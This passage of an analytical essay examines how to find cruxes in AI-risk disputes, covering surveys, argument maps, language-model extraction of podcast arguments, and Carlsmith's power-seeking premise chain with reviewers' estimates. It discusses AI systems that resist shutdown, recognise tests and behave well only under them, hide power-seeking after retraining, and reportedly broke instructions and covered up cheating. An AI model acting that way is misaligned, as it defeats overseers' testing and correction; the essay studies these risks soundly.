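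People who knew these terms tended to be more concerned about AI risk. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

The survey is weak evidence for this, though it may be true of some people. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about the risks, and safety researchers know the terms because they work with them. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so knowing the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer.

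Field also ran an experiment in which each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. One was by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, two were other warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the texts had similar effects. Only 87 people completed the experiment, and a few minutes of reading can't replace knowing a subject. Still, if skeptics doubted the risk mainly because they hadn't heard an argument they would accept, the effect would probably have been larger.

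Field could have tested this more directly by explaining instrumental convergence to the people who didn't know it, asking whether they accepted it, and then asking whether their estimate of the risk had changed. Without that follow-up, we can't tell from the survey which statements are cruxes. Otto couldn't have given his main objection, since none of the nine statements is about testing.

Volunteer samples also limit how far the percentages generalize. About 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and 43% of them thought the risks overstated. The share among everyone emailed could be anywhere from about 4%, if no non-respondents thought so, to about 94%, if they all did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the response rate alone can't narrow the range. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. A researcher can roughly gauge the bias by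 pressing a small random sample of non-respondents to answer one or two questions.

### Catalogs built from texts

In 2024 AI Impacts published a list of ten arguments that AI poses an existential risk, with counterarguments. One argument is that capable systems with bad goals could defeat humanity. Others are that AI could make decisions too quickly for people to stay in control, and that people could use AI to build terrible weapons. Separating the arguments is useful because an objection often answers only one of them. For example, if AI never has goals of its own, that answers the argument about bad goals but not the one about weapons.

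Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, worked in the opposite direction. They collected criticisms of the existential risk debate from interviews, opinion pieces and blog posts, and rebuilt three of them as explicit premises and conclusions:

- The Distraction Argument is that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms that AI causes today.
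- The Argument from Human Frailty locates the danger in people's failings and in how they use AI, rather than in AI itself.
- The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument is that people would have several chances to step in before AI could cause a catastrophe.

They give the Distraction Argument two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates and push for self-regulation, helps AI companies frame the discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

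Swoboda and colleagues then ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose to $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the previous year's total, but they find no evidence that warnings of extinction caused the increase. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the warnings. More investment could also pay for work on both present and future harms.

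The Distraction Argument is an objection to how people divide their attention, so it could be a crux for what a newspaper should cover or what a legislature should do first. Even a perfect version wouldn't lower the probability of catastrophe, and someone could accept it and still put the risk at 20%. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* makes a similar move openly, claiming that the real counterargument concerns "the framing" rather than the probabilities. A catalog should list such objections separately from those about how likely catastrophe is. Otherwise, critics will seem to have given weak reasons for a low estimate when they were arguing about something else.

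The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument is relevant to the estimate, and W is a specific version of it. Testing would be one of the checkpoints. To use the general argument, Vera and Otto would need to agree on what the other checkpoints are and how likely people are to act at each.

Reading takes less effort than interviewing, and it can include people who would never answer a survey. But Swoboda and colleagues don't attribute the arguments they reconstruct to any particular critic, and they say they are less concerned with the exact views of the people they quote. That is reasonable if the aim is to judge the best version of an argument, but someone should show the reconstruction to a few critics before treating it as what critics believe.

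A list without weights can also mislead. Suppose 40 people in 100 object that AI is only software, and dropping that objection would move them from 2% to 3% on average. Ten others rely on testing, and learning that it would fail would move them from 1% to 10%. A list ordered by frequency puts the software objection first, but that objection accounts for a total of 40 percentage points of possible movement, compared with 90 for the testing objection. The catalogs above don't allow this calculation because they don't record how much anyone would move.

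### From an open letter to a candidate crux

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker declined because he regards formal debates as a spectator sport, but he gave his arguments. Alexander answered with his own open letter. In November Pinker replied at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), noting that Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three.

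Alexander begins with Pinker's objection that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity that can grow until it amounts to omniscience. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and he expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent still. He cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on a benchmark. He accepts that AI is better at some things than others, but argues that if it keeps improving, it will eventually pass people even at the things it does worst.

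The objection contains two claims that are better tested separately. On whether AI will keep improving across the board, the record supports Alexander, who reminds Pinker that in 2022 and 2023 he doubted what language models would be able to do. But IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on Pinker's letter, notes that he already admits he underestimated them. He still thinks people exaggerate the risk of extinction. So his view probably never depended on his low expectations of language models, and further proof that AI is improving is unlikely to change it.

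The claim about observation and experiment looks more promising. An AI system could beat people at every exam and still have to wait for an experiment to finish. A first candidate crux might be that even a system that outdoes people at all intellectual work would need years of trial and error in the physical world before it could overpower them, which would give people time to notice.

Alexander could accept this and keep his estimate, though, so the candidate fails as a crux for him. He helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. In the ending Pinker quotes, a superintelligent system waits until its makers seem to have solved alignment, cures most diseases, covers land with factories, and only then kills nearly everyone. By then, such a system would have had plenty of practice in the physical world, with people's approval.

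What remains is why an AI system would turn on people at all. According to IT之家, Pinker thinks that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. The case for concern doesn't require that desire. By instrumental convergence, a system might resist shutdown simply because it can't finish its task once it is off. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, an exchange from 2022, wondered whether Pinker had simply never read about this idea. He may know it and find it unconvincing, so a better candidate would put the idea to a test:

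*AI systems that nobody has trained to protect themselves will often evade oversight or shutdown when this helps them finish a task, and more capable systems will do it more often.*

The wording describes behavior and avoids words like "want", which would start another argument. A Breakthrough Journal article says there is little evidence that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face of their own volition, but it also says the agents broke their instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating. People who disagree about volition can still count such actions. Pinker and Alexander would still have to put a number on "often" and agree on which systems and tests to use.

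Next, Alexander and Pinker would each have to say what the answer would change. Asking about a decision would work better than asking for a probability, which may not be productive with Pinker. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical commentary (Robbins, 2026), quotes him dismissing such estimates as "moods with decimal points". Robbins observes that both men think AI is dangerous, want regulation and oppose a ban. But IT之家 reports that Alexander also wants an international agreement to slow AI development, while Pinker recommends careful safety engineering with independent oversight. Pinker could say whether he would support a slowdown if the candidate claim proved true, and Alexander whether he would stop supporting one if the behavior became rarer as systems improved.

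If Pinker said no because engineers would find the problem in testing and fix it, the conversation would have reached W. He might instead say that he distrusts any forecast built from a long series of assumptions, a complaint he made about the AI risk debate in a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). In that case, a finding about how AI systems behave might not move him much, and he and Alexander would first have to discuss how far to trust such forecasts.

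## Argument maps, drawn by hand and extracted by language models

An argument map shows what Otto's point about testing rests on and what would undermine it, which a catalog of objections can leave out. Each box in the diagram holds one claim, and lines show which claims support or attack which others. The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore was charting the evidence in court cases this way by 1913, but large maps were tedious to draw until software made it easy to move the boxes around.

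### How to draw a map

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes the conventions Princeton students learned for mapping philosophy papers. The first four steps below largely follow these conventions. The fifth adapts a map to a dispute between two people.

1. Write the conclusion at the top as a full sentence that someone could deny.
2. Put the reasons underneath. Group premises that support the conclusion only together, and keep independent reasons apart. To tell the difference, suppose one premise is false and ask whether the other still gives any reason to accept the conclusion.
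3. Add the premises that the argument needs but nobody stated, and mark them as unstated. To find them, imagine someone who accepts every stated premise and still rejects the conclusion. What would that person have to deny?
4. Attach each objection to the particular claim it attacks. Objections have premises too, and some of those may also be unstated.
5. Have each person go through the map from the bottom up and mark the claims they accept. The lowest claims on which they differ are the best places to look for a crux. If they accept all the same supporting claims but disagree about the claim above, then a premise is still missing or they disagree about how much the support is worth.

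Otto's argument for W, the warning claim, might look like this:

- Dangerous autonomy would show up in testing before it caused a catastrophe.
  - *Because* (these premises work only together):
    - AI abilities grow gradually, so weaker systems will try dangerous things before stronger ones do.
    - Weaker systems will try them clumsily enough for testers to notice.
      - *However:* systems will learn to recognize tests, and to behave well during them, while they are still too weak to cause a catastrophe.
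    - *Unstated:* developers will test every such system before they put it to use.
  - *Because* (an independent reason):
    - Testers will learn to read a system's plans from its internal workings.
    - *Unstated:* they will learn this before anyone builds a system that could cause a catastrophe.

Vera and Otto both accept that abilities grow gradually, and neither counts on testers learning to read a system's plans in time. They disagree about the objection, which Vera accepts and Otto doesn't. The map also shows a premise Otto hadn't thought about. A company might let a new system write code in its own offices for months before testing it for dangerous abilities. Then the first sign of trouble could come from real use, however good the tests are. So Otto has to defend a claim about how companies behave as well as one about how AI systems behave.

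Vera can defeat Otto's first reason by refuting any one of its three premises, but that wouldn't affect the independent reason below it. In conversation, people can easily think a view has been refuted when only one of the reasons for it has.

### What mapping does for students, and what nobody has tested

Most research on argument mapping tests whether it teaches students to reason. Researchers usually report an effect size, which is the gain in average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

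van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, pooled 26 studies of one-semester courses and got an effect of about 0.7. For the 15 courses that used mapping as their main activity, it was 0.85. Other meta-analyses suggest that students gain about 0.11 from a semester of college alone and 0.34 from college courses in critical thinking of all kinds. A later meta-analysis, which Clearing House Unterricht (2023) summarizes, covered learners from elementary school to adulthood and put the average for critical-thinking teaching at 0.30.

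These comparisons strongly favor mapping, but the 26 studies tested students before and after a course without a control group. The figures for other kinds of teaching come from different students, who often took different tests. Many of the 26 studies were unpublished, and van Gelder helped develop mapping software. He acknowledged that nobody had yet run a large randomized trial.

Cullen and colleagues compared 105 first-year Princeton students who took a 12-week seminar in argument mapping between 2013 and 2017 with a control group of 56 other first-years, recruited mainly from those who had wanted a place in the seminar and hadn't got one. Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start and end of the semester. The seminar students improved by 2.6 questions on average and the control group by 0.5, a difference with an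 effect size of 0.71. A grader who didn't know which students had taken the seminar also gave the seminar students higher marks for their essays.

It is unclear how much of this came from the maps. The seminar students spent five and a half hours a week on problem sets and got detailed individual feedback, while the control group had no special training in analyzing arguments. Cullen and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the diagrams from that of the teaching. They also report that in other recent studies, students who took both LSAT questions and the California Critical Thinking Skills Test gained only a third as much on the LSAT questions. Most earlier studies of mapping used the California test, so van Gelder's 0.7 may be too high. *Charting the field* (2025), a review of 45 studies, still reports limited robust evidence and few large controlled experiments.

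None of this research shows whether a map helps people settle a dispute, though two of the studies come close in subject. *Exploring the Effects of Argument Map-Supported Online Group Debate Activities* looked at the critical thinking of students who used maps to debate each other. *Using Digital Concept Maps in Conflict Resolution Studies* looked at the skills, knowledge and confidence of students learning about conflict resolution.

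Learning to argue better may not teach people more about the subject. Clearing House Unterricht also summarizes a 2014 meta-analysis by Wecker and Fischer of computer programs that students use to argue and learn together. The programs improved argumentation skills somewhat (effect size 0.39) but had no effect on how much students learned about the subject. Similarly, Vera and Otto could get better at arguing about tests without learning anything about how well tests work.

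A direct trial of argument mapping would be fairly cheap. Researchers could recruit pairs who disagree about AI risk and randomly assign half the pairs to build a map together and the other half to talk for the same length of time. They would record each person's probabilities before and after, and ask each person to summarize their partner's view for the partner to approve.

### Four papers and a software developer

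Mapping a whole scientific debate takes far more work than mapping Otto's argument. *Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond* (Hahn, Madsen and Reed, 2022) proposes doing it for policymakers, who otherwise tend to hear from a few prominent experts. A group of researchers would map the published arguments and ask the main proponents of each theory to correct the map. Then a much larger sample of the field would vote and comment on it. Policymakers would get the map and the poll results.

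Hahn and colleagues have tried only the map-building stage. They took four papers on whether people understand frequencies ("40 out of 100") better than probabilities ("40%"), from a literature spread across dozens of journals. Each analyst mapped the first paper alone, and then they all met to compare results. From experience, Hahn and colleagues expected the analysts to see different structures in the same text, and they don't think a text with even a moderately complex argument has one true structure. They judge a map by whether it suits its purpose.

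The analysts had to decide how much detail to include. An experimental result rests on a design, data, statistics and an interpretation, and any of these could have its own box. They left out most details of method that nobody in the debate had challenged. They copied the papers' wording, changing it only to shorten it, because paraphrasing would add their own interpretation. For the same reason, they preferred a plain "supports" link to finer labels for different kinds of evidence.

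They also needed a software developer because the program couldn't properly handle one paper citing another. Hahn and colleagues were encouraged by the result but describe the process as labor-intensive.

Treating an unchallenged claim as common ground would work less well for AI risk than it does among specialists who have been criticizing each other's experiments for almost 30 years. People who argue about AI often come from different fields and have never read each other's work, so a claim may go unchallenged because nobody on the other side has noticed it. Asking the proponents to correct the map would catch some of these cases.

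### The Cottier–Shah diagram

In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah mapped a larger part of the debate. The main boxes in their diagram hold hypotheses phrased as questions, with no single conclusion at the top. Arrows marked "yes", "no" or "defer" lead from these hypotheses to others, to scenarios where things go wrong, and to approaches researchers might take. Cottier and Shah warn that the arrows stand for "flows of evidence or soft relations" rather than strict logical implications.

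The accompanying text describes 15 hypotheses, five of which are closely relevant to Vera and Otto's dispute. The last column below applies those five to W, which Cottier and Shah don't discuss.

| Hypothesis | Question | What a "yes" would mean for W |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agentive AGI? | Will the first AGI behave like a single agent pursuing a goal without limit? | Less likely, since such a system may have reason to deceive testers |
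| Discontinuity to AGI? | Will abilities jump suddenly on the way to the first such agent? | Less likely, since weaker systems would have little time to reveal the danger |
| Inconspicuous failure? | Will a catastrophic failure be overwhelmingly hard to recognize or anticipate? | Probably false |
| Creeping failure? | Could small problems build up to a catastrophe as people come to rely on AI? | Possibly true but of little help, since people might see the problems and carry on |
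| Broad basin for corrigibility? | Will a system that tries to help its overseer also tend to correct small errors in its own goals? | Less important, since there would be fewer dangerous systems to catch |

The diagram shows where a disagreement might come from. Cottier and Shah think the answer to "Inconspicuous failure?" depends significantly on the answer to "Agentive AGI?". Someone who expects hidden failures will want something close to a proof that a system is safe before anyone runs it, while someone who doesn't can more easily accept correcting problems as they appear. So Vera and Otto's argument about tests may come from a disagreement over whether the first AGI will be an agent.

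The diagram doesn't show how likely any hypothesis is, how strong an arrow is, or who believes what, although the text attributes a few views. A missing arrow is also hard to interpret. A commenter asked why one arrow led from AGI agents to people being outcompeted economically rather than to a different box. One of the two authors, replying some months after drawing the diagram, couldn't be certain of the original reason. He thought the suggested arrow might make sense, but that the connection was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget".

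Cottier and Shah included ideas they found plausible in their diagram and left out premises that seemed uncontroversial among people working on AI safety. One such premise is that AI systems will operate in settings where a failure could be catastrophic. A skeptic from outside the field may reject this premise, but the diagram has no box for that disagreement. One commenter pointed out that the diagram covers mainly technical questions. It leaves out, for example, misuse of AI and whether AI researchers will be careful without being made to.

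### Extracting arguments from a podcast

Language models can read much more text than Hahn and colleagues' analysts could. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used them to map what guests had said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. The models first summarized each guest's statements about AI, then extracted the guest's conclusions and the chain of premises behind each one. At each stage, two models worked separately, and a third compared their answers with the source and made the final decision.

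Koçak and colleagues sort premises into five types. The percentages in this table come from their comparison, described below, of optimists and pessimists about existential risk.

| Type | What it asserts | Example from a guest | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual | Something is or was the case | Formal verification can never give complete certainty | 38.6% | 19.0% |
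| Forecast | Something will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Causal | One thing brings about or prevents another | Personal AI assistants will block attempts by other AIs to manipulate people | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | What a term means or what counts as what | Permanent control of superintelligence amounts to a perpetual safety machine | 5.5% | 4.0% |

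Three operators connect the premises. A plus sign (+) joins premises that work together, an arrow (⇒) leads from premises to what they imply, and a caret (^) attaches a value judgment to a claim, as in "automation widens inequality ^ inequality is a serious harm". Otto's first reason would be three premises joined by plus signs, with an arrow to W.

The models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects. For 76% of them, the argument needed at least one premise that the guest hadn't stated, which the models supplied by assuming the guest meant to be coherent. Guests left 42.5% of their value judgments and 39.7% of their definitions unstated, but only about 5% of their forecasts.

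For existential risk, Koçak and colleagues paired each of the 87 optimistic conclusions with each of the 106 pessimistic ones and removed pairs from the same speaker, which left 9,182. They then used the models to check whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. The check found a conflict in 7,526 pairs, or 82%. It found one in only 37% of the opposed pairs about jobs and 26% of those about human relationships, so optimists and pessimists on those subjects were often making claims that could both be true.

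For each conflicting pair, the models looked for divergences, meaning incompatible claims about the same thing. A divergence is derivative if it would disappear once the two speakers settled another one; otherwise it is a root. The models found 19,499 divergences about existential risk and classified 12,761 of them as roots.

About two thirds of the roots were causal claims or forecasts. Factual claims made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the roots, while forecasts made up 11% of the premises and 26% of the roots. These guests seem to disagree much less about the present state of AI than about what will happen and why. If so, more facts about today's systems will help resolve these disagreements only where they bear on a forecast or a causal claim. Experiments on whether systems behave differently in tests would do so.

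All 9,182 pairs come from 193 conclusions, so one unusual conclusion can affect about a hundred pairs. Koçak and colleagues allow for this by resampling the conclusions, and the main pattern holds. Forecasts exceed their share of the premises by 15 percentage points (95% interval: 11 to 19).

A root divergence isn't necessarily a crux. A disagreement counts as a root if settling it would remove another disagreement, even if neither person would then change their conclusion.

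### LeCun and Yampolskiy

One of the pairs shows what the method can do and where it may go wrong. The AI researcher Yann LeCun concluded that the catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can manage them through gradual development and countermeasures. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concluded that controlling superintelligence is effectively impossible in the long run, because nobody can guarantee permanent safety. The models found seven divergences and classified three as roots:

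- Will AI develop gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? (forecast)
- If some AI systems go rogue, can good ones stop them and make the failure recoverable? (causal)
- People have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Does that history apply to a risk that allows no second chance? (factual)

The other four divergences supposedly depend on the first question. For example, LeCun thinks developers can add guardrails as systems improve, while Yampolskiy says permanent safety would require enormously complex software to stay free of bugs for a century or more.

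This is much clearer than two long interviews, and anyone trying to reconcile the two men's views could start from it. But the classification looks doubtful in places. In the first root, the models contrast LeCun's forecast that superintelligence will emerge gradually with Yampolskiy's forecast that AI systems will keep improving, modify themselves and meet malicious people, but both could happen. If Yampolskiy came to agree that progress will be gradual, he would probably still say that guardrails can't guarantee safety for a century, so their disagreement about guardrails wouldn't disappear as the models predict. The second and third roots both depend on his claim that there is no second chance, so they may be one disagreement.

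Koçak and colleagues conclude that Yampolskiy and LeCun don't differ over values, since both regard extinction as unacceptable. But they could still differ over how much risk of extinction is tolerable. Yampolskiy asks for a guarantee of safety, while LeCun compares AI to jet engines, which engineers made safer over decades without one. Someone who accepted both LeCun's account of how engineering works and Yampolskiy's point about guarantees would still have to decide how small a chance of extinction is acceptable. None of the seven divergences covers that question of values.

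A second pair shows a gap in the five types. The investor Marc Andreessen told Fridman that arguments for existential risk can't be tested and so are closer to religion than to science. Eliezer Yudkowsky described in some detail how an AI system might escape. The models classified the question of whether such arguments are testable as factual, but much of the dispute is about what counts as evidence. Pinker's distrust of forecasts built on many assumptions also concerns what counts as evidence. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme has no separate category for such disagreements.

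### What the human reviewers checked

To test the extraction, two doctoral students learned the scheme, mapped 30 of the summaries themselves, and then judged the models' versions. In the first round, on output from November 2025, one or both students had reservations about 11 of 109 chains. Koçak and colleagues repeated the test with the same 30 summaries on output from June 2026. This time both students accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation and found nothing invented.

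This is good evidence that the models can turn a summary into a chain of premises. But language models had written the summaries, so errors in them could have gone unnoticed. The students also didn't check the divergences or which of them were roots, and the findings about why people disagree depend on both.

For those later steps, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed with each other. On existential risk, both models found the same conflict 74% of the time and placed it at exactly the same premises 60% of the time. They agreed about 73.5% of the time on whether a divergence was a root. Some of this agreement is due to chance, as with the interview codes in the previous section. If each model called about 65% of divergences roots, the proportion in the final results, they would agree 55% of the time by chance, which makes Cohen's kappa about 0.4. The models may also agree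 because they make the same mistake. The split between causal claims, forecasts and facts is probably more reliable than the count of roots, because it changes little when Koçak and colleagues include every divergence.

The premises that the models supply also need checking, because each is a guess about what would make an argument coherent, and people's arguments aren't always coherent. Koçak and colleagues rely on these premises to answer the worry that speakers hide their values, pointing out that the models recover unstated values. They add that opposing experts who worked together for months in an earlier project also differed mainly over causes and forecasts.

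### Size, sincerity and weight

Maps become unreadable as they grow. According to Hahn and colleagues, Rationale, a well-known mapping program, works well for a single argument but poorly for larger debates. The debate website Kialo can handle many more users and claims, but only by simplifying the structure of the arguments. Letting readers hide parts of a map helps, though they may then miss a connection between two hidden parts. Koçak and colleagues compressed the existential risk debate by grouping arguments that rely on the same mechanism, but still had 38 mechanisms on the optimistic side and 32 on the pessimistic side.

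A map made from texts records what people said, which may differ from what they believe, as Koçak and colleagues state explicitly. A guest on a popular podcast may choose the argument that is easiest to explain, or leave out the one that would embarrass an employer. A map can also compare a remark from 2018 with one from 2026, although both speakers saw AI change enormously in between.

Even a short and sincere map leaves out how probable each claim is and how much it supports the next. Cullen and colleagues' students could draw thicker lines for stronger reasons, but there is no rule for adding them up. Later projects have attached probabilities to an extended version of the Cottier–Shah diagram and produced software that turns texts into belief networks. If the map of Otto's argument had no numbers, he and Vera could agree on every box and line in it, and both think the objection has some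 force, even though she puts W at 70% and he puts it at 95%.

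## Breaking the case for catastrophe into premises with probabilities

A premise chain takes the claims that an argument map connects with lines and gives each one a probability. The person building it writes the argument as a series of claims that must all be true for the conclusion to follow. They estimate each claim on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and then multiply. For three premises:

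P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The multiplication rule is a theorem, so the disputes are about whether anyone can estimate the conditional probabilities well and whether a catastrophe requires every premise on the list.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) sets out a chain of premises to which many other people have since assigned their own probabilities. Joe Carlsmith wrote it while working on existential risk at the foundation Open Philanthropy. The chain covers only existential catastrophes that happen by 2070 and in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. By existential catastrophe he means, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilization.

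The chain is about what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and it understands reasonably well what it could do with power over people.

| Premise | Claim about the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
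| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
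| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that all the premises above it are true. Carlsmith's 65% for high-impact failures, for example, is his estimate of the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster if people can build APS systems, have strong reasons to, and find it much easier to build dangerous ones that look fine than safe ones. Without those assumptions, his estimate is 14%.

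W, the warning claim, isn't in the table, but much of Carlsmith's reasoning depends on something like it. He expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems unless a system deceives the testers, which lowers his probability for alignment difficulty. He also expects quite a few smaller incidents before a trillion-dollar one, which lowers his probability for high-impact failures. So Vera and Otto would have to enter their disagreement about W in at least two places. Neel Nanda, who reviewed the report, suggested giving warnings their own premise. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), which uses a similar list of claims, adds a precondition that Vera would probably also want in the chain, that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

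Carlsmith considered his numbers rough. When he tried low and high estimates for the premises, the overall probability of catastrophe ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the overall probability to more than 10%. He didn't publish new probabilities for the premises with it, so readers can't tell which ones he had revised.

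### Which premise carries the gap?

Open Philanthropy published twelve reviews of the report, most with a probability for every premise. The instructions in *Alignment report reviewer questions* called for only rough numbers, because the claims are imprecise. Two of the reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ben Garfinkel, gave final estimates that differed by a factor of about 100.

| Premise | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Ratio | Natural logarithm of the ratio |
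| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines | 77% | 30% | 2.57 | 0.94 |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 0.12 |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 15% | 5.00 | 1.61 |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 50% | 1.80 | 0.59 |
| Disempowerment | 95% | 30% | 3.17 | 1.15 |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 75% | 1.31 | 0.27 |
| Whole chain | 43.5% | 0.405% | 107.5 | 4.68 |

The ratio between the two totals is the product of the six ratios above it. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, so each premise has its own share of the gap. If Kokotajlo's probabilities are k₁ to k₆ and Garfinkel's are g₁ to g₆, then:

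ln(total K / total G) = ln(k₁/g₁) + ln(k₂/g₂) + … + ln(k₆/g₆)

Alignment difficulty accounts for 1.61 of the 4.68, or about a third. Disempowerment accounts for a quarter and timelines for a fifth. Incentives account for very little of it, so the two men could skip that subject.

Measuring the change in percentage points would give a less stable answer. If Garfinkel adopted Kokotajlo's number for alignment difficulty, his total would rise by 1.6 points, from 0.4% to 2.0%. If Kokotajlo adopted Garfinkel's number, his own total would fall by 35 points, from 44% to 9%. Both totals change by a factor of five, so their logarithms change by the same amount.

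The largest term shows where to look for a crux, but "alignment difficulty" is still a topic rather than a specific question. Garfinkel thought it plausible that developers would find it easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares expected that developers who caught a system making dangerous plans would retrain it until the plans disappeared from view, which would remove only the signs their tools could detect. A candidate crux would therefore be whether training against visible power-seeking removes the tendency or hides it. Vera and Otto reached nearly the same question in a conversation about pausing AI development.

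A chain of premises can also reveal a disagreement that a survey of totals would miss. David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both put the risk at about 2%, but Wallace gave 10% for timelines and 95% for high-impact failures, while the engineer gave 90% and 10%. These are their two largest differences, and they almost cancel because they push the totals in opposite directions. If both learned that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, Wallace's total would rise to about 17% (he gave no number for the last premise, so this counts any disempowerment as a catastrophe), while the engineer's would rise only to 2.5%.

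### Twelve reviewers and the superforecasters

The twelve reviewers' totals range from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with six at 2% or below. Ten of them gave separate, easily compared numbers, but Soares combined some premises, and an anonymous computer scientist left one blank and may have misread another. In 2022 and 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment also put the six premises to a group of superforecasters, who first answered alone, then challenged each other on a shared platform and updated their forecasts. The last column gives the median of their final forecasts in May 2023.

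| Premise | Lowest and highest of the ten reviewers | Range without the two lowest and two highest | Superforecasters' median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines | 10% to 90% | 30% to 75% | 80% |
| Incentives | 20% to 90% | 50% to 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.1% to 80% | 30% to 75% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 10% to 95% | 40% to 90% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 0.5% to 95% | 30% to 80% | 5% |
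| Catastrophe (nine answers) | 50% to 98% | 75% to 98% | 40% |

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment have the widest ranges because one reviewer, David Thorstad, gave them 0.1% and 0.5%. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for each, his total would have been 0.7% instead of 0.00002%. Without Thorstad, timelines and high-impact failures vary most, by a factor of about nine. In the trimmed ranges, which are a better guide, four of the premises vary by factors of 2.3 to 2.7, while incentives and catastrophe vary much less. These reviewers mostly agreed that people would want to build APS systems and that permanent disempowerment would be terrible.

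The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three premises and much lower ones for the last three. Their estimates imply that people will probably build APS systems and may well find them hard to align, but will usually contain the damage. The product of their medians is 0.2%, about a twenty-fifth of Carlsmith's total. On a logarithmic scale, the disempowerment premise accounts for 65% of that gap (2.08 of 3.20). Anyone trying to narrow the disagreement should therefore ask what would happen after an AI system had done a trillion dollars of damage.

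Their median for the whole chain was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the median of many people's totals needn't equal the product of their medians. But a log-ratio split of medians then describes a typical forecaster who may not exist, so it is better to split the gap between individual forecasters where possible.

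The last premise mixes forecasting with ethics. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who gave it 50%, thought uncorrected systems would probably have only subtly wrong values, which might even be better than human ones. Carlsmith pointed out that the superforecasters' 40% is substantially a philosophical judgment, and was less inclined to defer to it. A good record of forecasting elections and wars is weak evidence that someone is right about what makes a future valuable. Carlsmith said the exercise as a whole had moved him somewhat, though not heavily, toward lower numbers.

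### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people shouldn't estimate probabilities this way at all. In what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, someone lists many stages on the way to an event, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny overall probability. Someone can do this for almost any event, including ones that go on to happen.

The main example in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's numbers, Trump had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

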